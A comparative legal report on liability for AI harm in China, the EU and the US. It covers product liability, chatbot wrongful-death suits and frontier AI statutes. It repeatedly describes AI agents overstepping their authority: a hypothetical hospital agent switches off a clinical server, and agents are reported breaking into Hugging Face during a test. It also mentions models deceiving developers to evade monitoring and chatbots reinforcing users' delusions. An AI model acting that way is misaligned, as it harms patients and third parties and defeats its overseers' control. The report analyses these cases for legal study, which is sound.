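Presumed fault needs a specific legal provision, so the court could not have created a general presumption through an opinion even if its judges had wanted one. Its choice was therefore not quite a rejection of the scholars' argument, and legislators could still create the presumption in an AI law. The choice does show that a proposal needs the right kind of official text. The notice procedure, for example, could be introduced through guidance because it adapted an existing rule.

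The negative list has not become law either, and China does not generally require a permit to develop dangerous AI. The obstacle is again partly legal, because Chinese ministries cannot create new permits through their own rules.

### Scholars following officials

Officials, rather than scholars, put an AI law on China's agenda. The State Council announced its plan first, and the Model Law appeared later the same summer. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, 2024) is a symposium that brought together people who had worked on the two drafts. Its editors wrote in their introduction that most scholars by then favoured faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and detailed rules. Scholars may have helped to keep the law on the agenda.

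The Model Law also borrowed official wording. Its Article 14, which includes a list of banned content, reproduces most of Article 4 of the July 2023 rules on generative AI. Other parts came from older statutes. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 already required companies that process personal data to disprove fault, and its largest fine, 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of revenue, is the same as in the 2024 draft. The presumption of fault that scholars proposed to legislators for AI was therefore partly an extension of a rule the legislators had already written.

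These borrowings from existing law are easier to establish than scholars' influence on legislation, because long passages match and it is clear which text came first. Borrowing also makes sense as a strategy, since legislators may find a draft easier to adopt if much of its language is already law. But it makes later resemblances harder to interpret. If a future AI law has the same fines as the 2024 draft, for example, both may have copied them from the data statute.

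### Policy signals and research money

The state also affects which questions scholars ask. In 2017 the State Council's AI development plan called for jurists to research civil and criminal responsibility and clarify AI's status as a legal subject. Debate about whether a machine can be guilty grew quickly in the following years. Liu Yanhong considered much of that debate a false problem and blamed it on weak reasoning about robots, but the plan had also given jurists an official reason to take up the question.

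China's plan to draft an AI law has also prompted scholarship. A June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配*, says that China's overall approach to regulation has become a key question because the country has declared its intention to legislate. The essay criticises demands for early, strict and comprehensive rules, and argues that regulation should match what a system can do and the task it is used for. An official announcement can therefore prompt opposition to strict regulation as well as support for it.

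Research grants work in a similar way. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, acknowledge a major grant from the National Social Science Fund for research on internet governance. The grant evidently did not stop them from criticising current Chinese legislation for unclear aims, an uncertain choice of regulator and rigid methods. They also want a clear minimum standard of safety, so that officials cannot interpret security so broadly that it damages innovation. But their main recommendation, a balance between development and safety, is also the government's stated policy. If a future law adopts that balance, its drafters could have taken it from Party documents rather than the article.

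## European Union rules on liability for AI

The European Union has already enacted some of what Chinese scholars have only proposed, including help for claimants who cannot prove what went wrong inside an AI system. Most of that help comes from the revised Product Liability Directive, a strict-liability law. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own legislation. The EU's AI Act applies directly and imposes duties on companies, but it gives injured people no right to compensation. National law governs most other claims, including those for ordinary negligence.

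### Bringing a product claim

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. As corrected in May 2026, it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old law still governs earlier products. If the hospital accident happened in Germany in 2027, and the developer had started selling the agent that January, the new directive would apply.

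The family would have little trouble showing that the agent is a product. Lawyers used to disagree about whether software was one, but the new definition includes it. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Free software also counts if a company supplies it in the course of business. The exemption for open-source software covers only code developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it is much narrower than the one in the Chinese scholars' 2024 draft. A company that published a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services would probably not qualify.

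The developer is liable as the manufacturer. If it built the agent on another company's model and the model was defective, the family could also sue that company as the maker of a component. If the developer is outside the EU, for example in China, the family could sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU. A firm that substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's involvement and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer.

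Only natural persons have a right to compensation, although their heirs, insurers and representatives can bring the claim. The directive covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. The family could therefore claim for the patient's death, but the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of restoring its records. Someone whose only complaint was a damaged reputation or a missed business opportunity could not claim either.

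Liability is less clear when false information leads to an injury. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing wrong health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product, and the preamble to the new directive says that information is not a product. If a chatbot recommended a fatal dose, its provider would argue that the harm came from information. The victim's family would reply that the defect was in the software that produced it. That argument seems stronger for a system designed to calculate doses, but courts have not yet decided the question.

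### When a system that keeps learning is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, the other products it will probably be used with, and how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

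The hospital agent's developer could not defend itself just by saying that nobody had programmed the shutdown. But a court would still have to decide how safe such an agent should be. If the agent disabled a clinical system once every 500 days and human technicians did so once every 300, the developer could argue that patients were safer with the agent. The family could answer that patients are entitled to expect an approval step before anything switches off their records. Under strict liability, the court does not have to decide whether the developer was careful, but this dispute over the agent's design raises many of the same questions.

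A later improvement does not by itself make the earlier version defective. The developer could therefore add the approval step after the accident without conceding the case.

### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The company usually has the evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can therefore obtain a court order for disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which is useful for material such as several million lines of logs.

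Article 10 then provides five presumptions, all of which the company may rebut.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | Possible use in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | The developer withholds its test results |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The agent lacks a form of human control that the law requires |
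| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | The agent switches off a server when asked to free up storage |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | Causation | An agent with no limit on shutdowns cuts doctors off from records |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can explain the agent's decision, but tests show that it exceeds its authority |

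The last presumption is the most important for opaque systems. It requires claimants to show only likelihood, which helps them much more in Germany than in Ireland. A German judge must normally be fully convinced of a fact, whereas an Irish judge needs to find it only more likely than not. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties". That wording may conflict with the directive, which generally bars states from setting stricter or more lenient rules.

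### What the developer can say in defence

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence is of little use to AI developers because it does not cover defects caused by software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still supply updates has that control. If an AI agent became dangerous after an update in June, its developer could not escape liability by showing that it was safe in January.

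The most disputed defence covers undiscoverable risks. The manufacturer must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer still controlled it. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. The five unauthorised actions in testing would probably defeat the defence, since they had already revealed the problem. The defence might also fail for a developer whose 10,000 tests found nothing, because anyone who runs enough tests can discover a flaw that appears once in 20,000 tasks. It is more plausible for failures that no existing test could reveal.

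States may depart from this defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany on the same facts.

The developer can use compliance with safety law as a defence only if the compliance itself caused the defect. Its terms of service cannot limit its liability to the injured person. The developer also cannot reduce what it owes the family by showing that the hospital was careless too, for instance by keeping no backup. It may, however, be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The family has three years to sue after it learns, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on sale, or after 25 years if an injury was slow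 to appear.

### Which states have changed their law

All 27 member states must bring their law into line by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania). Twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government promulgated it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. In Austria, consultation on a ministry's draft ended on 12 November, but no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December.

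Until a member state implements a directive, a claimant generally cannot enforce it against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the claimant may be able to seek compensation from the state, but both routes are less certain than a claim under a national law that implements the directive.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

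The European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 to help with claims based on fault. It would have covered harms outside product liability, such as discrimination, and allowed claims by companies and claims against users of AI as well as its makers.

Suppose a recruitment system trained on biased data rejected a qualified applicant. She suffered no injury or property damage, so she would have no product liability claim. Under the proposal, she could have asked a court to order disclosure of evidence about the system. If the company refused to comply, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. If she proved a relevant breach or the court presumed one, the court would generally also have presumed that the breach influenced the system's decision, provided this was reasonably likely. The company could have rebutted both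 presumptions.

The proposal was fairly modest, because it did not impose strict liability and a claimant who received the evidence still had to prove fault. But it addressed a difficulty for claimants, who may be able to show that a company used bad data without being able to trace the data's effect on a particular decision.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

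The argument resumed in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist vice-president, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay, and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, some of which are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, has also said that the Act is sufficient to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

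Van Sparrentak's point about testing exposes a gap in the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Even without this defence, Hugging Face would have no claim under the directive because it is a company. It would have to rely on national law and, in most countries, prove fault.

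Kokalari's reply does not answer this objection, because a regulator's fine does not compensate the victim. Her argument is stronger as a reason to wait, because the product rules have not yet taken effect and legislators will learn from the first cases which victims still go without compensation.

### How the AI Act can support a claim

A breach of the AI Act can help a claimant in both product liability and negligence claims. A court must consider relevant safety requirements when it decides whether a product is defective, and it presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage. In a negligence claim, a breach may be evidence of fault. Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code goes further and makes a person liable for culpably breaking a statute that protects others, although courts would have to decide which articles of the AI Act qualify.

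The Act's most useful duties for claimants concern high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and ensure appropriate accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts. A claimant injured before the relevant date cannot rely on a breach of these duties to establish a defect.

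Even after those dates, the two laws will overlap only partly. An applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment system could point to a breach of the AI Act, but has usually suffered no damage that the Product Liability Directive covers. The hospital agent caused a death, which the Product Liability Directive covers, but the agent's task is maintaining computers, which is not clearly on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The withdrawn directive would have helped the applicant, because it linked breaches of the Act to claims for other kinds of harm.

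The AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers must, for example, document their models and give information to companies that build on them, though free, open-source models are exempt from these two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models against theft and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Jahangir's guest Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that the Commission asked several developers about their safety practices about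 three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The developers reportedly included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

It is uncertain whether breaching these duties triggers the presumption of a defect. Systemic risks are by definition large in scale, so the developer of the model behind the hospital agent could argue that the duties were not meant to prevent one patient's death. That argument would be weaker if agents had shut down 50 hospitals in a week. In either case, the duties should produce test results and incident reports that a court could order the developer to disclose.

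### Google's invented scam in Munich

National courts already decide some AI cases without using either of these EU laws. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ruled in a case about an AI hallucination that had damaged two related publishing companies. When someone searched for one of them, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, then described the company as known for dubious business practices, explained how the supposed scam worked and advised readers what to do. It had confused the publishers with other firms. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention either publisher.

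The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address, so they used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and so had to act only when a violation was obvious. According to *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026), German courts have long treated conventional search engines this way, as indirect contributors to a wrong. The Munich court instead held Google directly responsible, because the summary used its own words and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the algorithm, and it could have compared the summary with its sources. The court also rejected the argument that readers could check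 the links themselves, because the answer looked complete and the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to verify it.

The court's most persuasive argument is that the publishers had nobody else to sue, since the linked websites had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a false statement that took some investigation to disprove. The publishers had complained, so the court did not decide whether a duty to check should begin only after a complaint.

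The court banned Google from repeating most of the accusations, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach, but awarded no damages. A German injunction of this kind does not require fault, whereas damages normally do, so the ruling does not make Google strictly liable for the publishers' losses. The court also found that the AI Act only allowed the publishers to complain to a regulator, which is further evidence that the Act is not enough.

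Google has said it will appeal the ruling, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). The article warns that chatbot companies cannot guarantee correct answers and so might leave countries that follow the ruling. That risk seems limited while the remedy is an order to stop repeating particular claims, but it would grow if courts also awarded damages for every error.

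Other German courts may not agree with the Munich court. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a decision four days after the Munich one, in which a Berlin court treated AI summaries as information from third-party websites and declined to attribute them to the search engine. The Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the decisions do not directly conflict. But the Berlin court assumed that users see a summary of other people's pages, and that assumption fits poorly when the summary makes an accusation that appears on none of those pages.

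### Electronic persons

None of these rules makes an AI system itself liable. In a February 2017 resolution, however, the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine eventually creating a legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated autonomous ones could become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, much as Shi Guanbin later did in China.

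More than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics opposed legal personality for robots in an open letter in 2018. They argued that the idea overestimated what robots could do and that neither human rights nor company law offered a suitable model, since a company still has people behind it. The Commission did not propose the status. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that legal personality was unnecessary because existing persons could bear the liability, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need it. The Product Liability Directive likewise makes manufacturers and other businesses liable.

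### Criminal liability under national law

The EU can set minimum rules for some serious cross-border crimes, but it has no general offence of causing death or injury through AI. The fines in the AI Act are administrative. National criminal law therefore determines whether someone at the developer can go to prison after a fatal accident.

In Germany, a prosecutor in the hospital case would probably rely on negligent homicide, which section 222 of the Criminal Code punishes with up to five years in prison or a fine. The prosecutor would have to prove that the release manager breached a duty of care, and that the death and the essential course of events were foreseeable. The prosecutor could not rely on the presumptions in the Product Liability Directive. The company could not be convicted, because German criminal law applies only to natural persons. But if a senior manager committed the offence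 in breach of the company's duties, the authorities could impose a regulatory fine on the company, normally up to 5 million euros for negligence, plus an amount to remove any profit from the offence.

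## United States rules on liability for AI

In the United States, state law mainly determines whether an AI company must pay for harm. Congress has passed no general statute on AI liability, so injured people rely on tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful harm that state judges have developed case by case. Federal courts hear many of these claims, usually because the parties come from different states, but they still apply state tort law.

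The family in the hospital case would probably sue for both negligence and product liability. Many states judge whether a product's design is defective by whether a reasonable alternative would have made it safer at an acceptable cost, so the family would point to the missing approval step. A product can also be defective because it lacks an adequate warning.

American claimants have strong powers to get evidence. Once a suit survives early attempts to dismiss it, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its employees under oath. The family could therefore expect to see the test reports on the five unauthorised actions.

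### When an app is a product

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service, which strict product liability does not cover. The first important ruling on chatbots departed from that view. It came in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had become attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*.

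In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or caused the death.

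In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman (2025) calls this distinction "completely nonsensical", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He is too dismissive of the easy cases, since a court can identify a missing age check without reading any conversations. But his objection is strong for a model that tends to agree with whatever its users believe, because that tendency comes from the design but shows up only in the model's words.

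Conway also found that the companies owed a duty of care, because releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She let Garcia sue Google as a component maker, because Google had allegedly built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman fears that any company that licenses a model could become strictly liable for whatever others build with it. The ruling need not cover companies that only license a model, because Garcia alleged that Google took a substantial part in the integration.

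Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle on confidential terms. No jury therefore decided whether the chatbot caused the death, and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning. More cases are likely, partly because many law firms now advertise for them, as AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* observes. (AEI is the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.)

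### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. The family could therefore continue with the negligence claims if the court decided that ChatGPT was a service rather than a product. A California judge had already ruled that social media platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims against them.

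OpenAI replied that the death resulted from misuse. It cited terms that forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). In most states, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it. A company can easily foresee that teenagers will ignore its terms of service, so OpenAI's better argument may be that Raine bypassed its safeguards.

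In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve such cases and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Lawyers were still filing new cases in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents the families, expects the case of Mathias Habib to join the coordinated cases. He was 15 and, his lawyers say, had no history of mental illness. That would help his family prove causation, because a defendant can otherwise argue that an existing illness explains the death.

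Some victims never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions, and a warning to users would have done little to protect her. A state suit concerns her death and a federal suit concerns his. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit until the state suit had finished (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

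OpenAI also faces a suit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. American courts rarely require one person to protect strangers from another, so this is a good defence if ChatGPT only failed to warn anyone. It is weaker if ChatGPT helped plan the attack, as a victim's widow alleges, because her claim would then concern something the company's own system did.

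State governments can avoid some of these difficulties because a state can usually win a deceptive marketing case without proving that the product caused a particular death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. Florida had brought a similar suit in June. The eight states also cite OpenAI's admissions about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa added a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents.

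### Free speech and platform immunity

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including companies' speech. Character.AI's lawyers argued that courts had consistently used the amendment to dismiss negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, even when the speech allegedly led a child to suicide. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes that argument as well supported by precedent. The lawyers also relied on users' right to receive speech. Conway accepted that the companies could raise this right on their users' behalf but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

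Goldman finds this absurd, because speech means stringing words together, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that the judge was wrong. A chatbot's answers probably can count as speech, but that would not settle the case. The law professor Mary Anne Franks, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, points out that the Constitution does not protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. A free-speech defence would hardly help the hospital agent's developer, since the agent killed the patient by switching off a server, which expressed nothing.

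A company's second defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. OpenAI relies on it in the Raine case. But a chatbot composes its own answers, so it is hard to say that someone else provided them, and an article in Daily Journal argues that the immunity does not cover AI companies in wrongful death cases. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge again rejected the defence for social media companies, even though they do publish other people's posts, and sent three cases to trial.

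### What frontier developers must disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They target catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The California and New York definitions are almost identical, according to Davis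 Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Large developers publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same, plus the findings of a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
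| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

A safety framework describes how the developer will identify catastrophic risks, reduce them and decide whether to release a model. Under the version the Illinois Senate passed, developers must also assess risks from models they use only internally and normally send the state a summary every three months. They must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

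The penalties are small for companies of this size, since $3 million is 0.6 per cent of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin. Individuals cannot sue for a breach of these duties, but the Illinois statute preserves existing rights and remedies, so an injured person can still sue for negligence.

### When a safety plan becomes evidence

A published framework could matter more in a negligence suit than in a penalty case. Suppose the hospital agent's developer had promised in its framework that a person would approve any action that could disable a clinical system, then released the agent without that step. American courts generally let a jury consider a company's own safety rules, though they do not treat those rules as the legal standard. The promise would show that the developer knew of the danger and considered the precaution practical.

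The breach of the statute might also help the family. Illinois penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. Depending on the state, breaking a safety statute can prove negligence, create a presumption of it or count only as evidence of it, provided the legislature meant to prevent that kind of harm. The developer would reply that these statutes concern disasters with more than 50 victims, and the hospital accident killed one person. The family could answer that Illinois also requires a report when loss of control of a model causes a single death.

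The family could also cite other companies' frameworks. If four competitors required approval for dangerous actions, the family could argue that a reasonable developer would have done the same. Showing that nobody in the industry took the precaution would not necessarily protect the developer. In a well-known 1932 case, a federal appeals court found tugboats unfit to go to sea because they lacked radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them.

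Following a framework would be evidence of care but not a complete defence. A rival bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have given developers much more protection. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not have been liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Developers could therefore have avoided liability for ordinary negligence in the worst accidents by publishing documents whose quality they largely controlled.

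The enacted laws create a milder problem by giving developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A developer that breaks a precise promise risks a penalty and a lost lawsuit. Audits will not fix this if they only check whether the developer did what it said it would do.

### Congress and the White House

Federal bills differ on whether to expand or limit liability for AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. It would settle whether AI systems are products, which Conway decided for only one app. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers disclose how those systems work. In the missed-tumour case, a developer that met the conditions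 could have had immunity, leaving the family to sue the hospital or the radiologist.

Congress could also override state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws* (2025) then described a draft executive order that would have the Department of Justice challenge state AI laws, and said the White House had reportedly put it on hold. President Trump signed a version that December. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

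In the meantime the states have set much of the national policy. Lawmakers estimate that the three states with frontier AI statutes cover nearly 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result essentially a national framework. A federal law that overrode these state statutes might also replace state tort law, depending on its wording. If it did so without creating a federal right to sue, injured people could lose their main route to compensation.

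### Weil's case for strict liability

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil wants liability to play a much larger role. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he identifies two weaknesses in current law: claimants have to prove negligence, and courts can seldom award punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to compensation for the victim.

Weil's answer to the first is strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting and keeping tigers. American law already applies strict liability to such "abnormally dangerous" activities, because they are uncommon and remain very risky even with reasonable care. Although AI is now common, only a few companies develop frontier systems.

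Strict liability still fails if the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected loss is only $5 million, because it can lose at most $50 billion. Weil writes in his Noema essay that a bankrupt company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

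Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes that courts add the missing liability to damages for smaller accidents. If the same model had a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident through a similar failure, a court could award $950 million in punitive damages on top of compensation for that accident. The developer's expected liability would then include the missing $95 million, giving it a reason to reduce the larger risk before releasing the model.

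The calculation depends heavily on the probability of disaster, which nobody knows. If it were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $95 million rather than $950 million, and experts disagree about such risks by far more than a factor of ten. The Constitution is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful, and $950 million would be 95 times the compensation for a $10 million accident. It has let courts consider harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, but not on a scale close to this.

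Causation would be difficult to prove even under strict liability. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, the developer would argue that the terrorist's crime, not its own activity, caused the deaths. Companies might also prevent small accidents without making a disaster less likely, as Weil concedes in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. For instance, the hospital agent's developer could block server shutdowns without correcting the agent's tendency to exceed its authority. Weil would therefore base the damages on how closely the accident is related to the catastrophic risk, which would make the court's task even harder.

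Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). An insurer that might have to pay would have a reason to inspect a developer's safety work. But insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and California, New York and Illinois generally bar insurance against punitive damages for a company's own misconduct. Without coverage, a developer would have to pay the $950 million itself, which would bankrupt a small one.

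The effect on innovation is harder to judge. A developer that paid for all the harm it caused but earned only part of the benefit might hold back useful systems. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the main problem of frontier AI, that developers impose risks on people who have not agreed to them. He was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Their position is more convincing for disasters that might give no warning, because a regulator can stop a release, while a court normally acts after harm. Strict liability for lesser injuries is the more practical half of Weil's proposal because it doesn't require estimating the chance of catastrophe.

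### Companies, crimes and AI personhood

Prosecutors can charge companies with more crimes in the United States than in China. Under US federal law, a company is generally guilty if an employee committed the offence at work and at least partly for the company's benefit, though many states require a senior manager's involvement for serious offences. The Californian electricity company PG&E pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its equipment started a wildfire. A US prosecutor in the hospital case might therefore be able to charge the developer as well as its release manager.

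The prosecutor would still have to prove somebody's state of mind. Ordinary carelessness is rarely enough for manslaughter, which usually requires recklessness or gross negligence. Releasing the agent after five harmless errors might not meet that standard, but hiding a test in which it had shut down a mock hospital's server probably would.

Hacking laws usually require intent, but an AI agent can break into a computer without instructions. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that under the main federal hacking statute a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". Techdirt points out that it is difficult to work out which person. If no employee intended the break-in, prosecutors may be unable to convict anyone.

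At least three states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognising it in 2024. These laws would block a scheme like Shi Guanbin's, in which an insured robot itself owes compensation, but they do not specify which person or company must pay instead.

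## Where Chinese, European and American liability concepts agree and differ

Chinese, European and American law all hold people and companies, not the AI system itself, liable for harm done through AI. This agreement on outcome would be deeper if courts also agreed on what counts as fault or a defect, and deeper still if they agreed on what evidence proves it.

If the hospital agent's developer had ignored the five unauthorised actions during testing, the patient's family would have a good chance of compensation in Shanghai, Munich or Chicago. But the Shanghai court would probably ask whether the developer had been careless, the Munich court could ask whether the agent was defective, and the Chicago court might ask both. The evidence could differ too. A Chinese court might count a regulatory filing and a security assessment in the developer's favour, as the Hangzhou court did for the chatbot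 company, while a Chicago jury would probably hear more about the developer's internal emails.

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible subject | People and organisations | People and companies | People and companies; at least three states rule out AI personhood |
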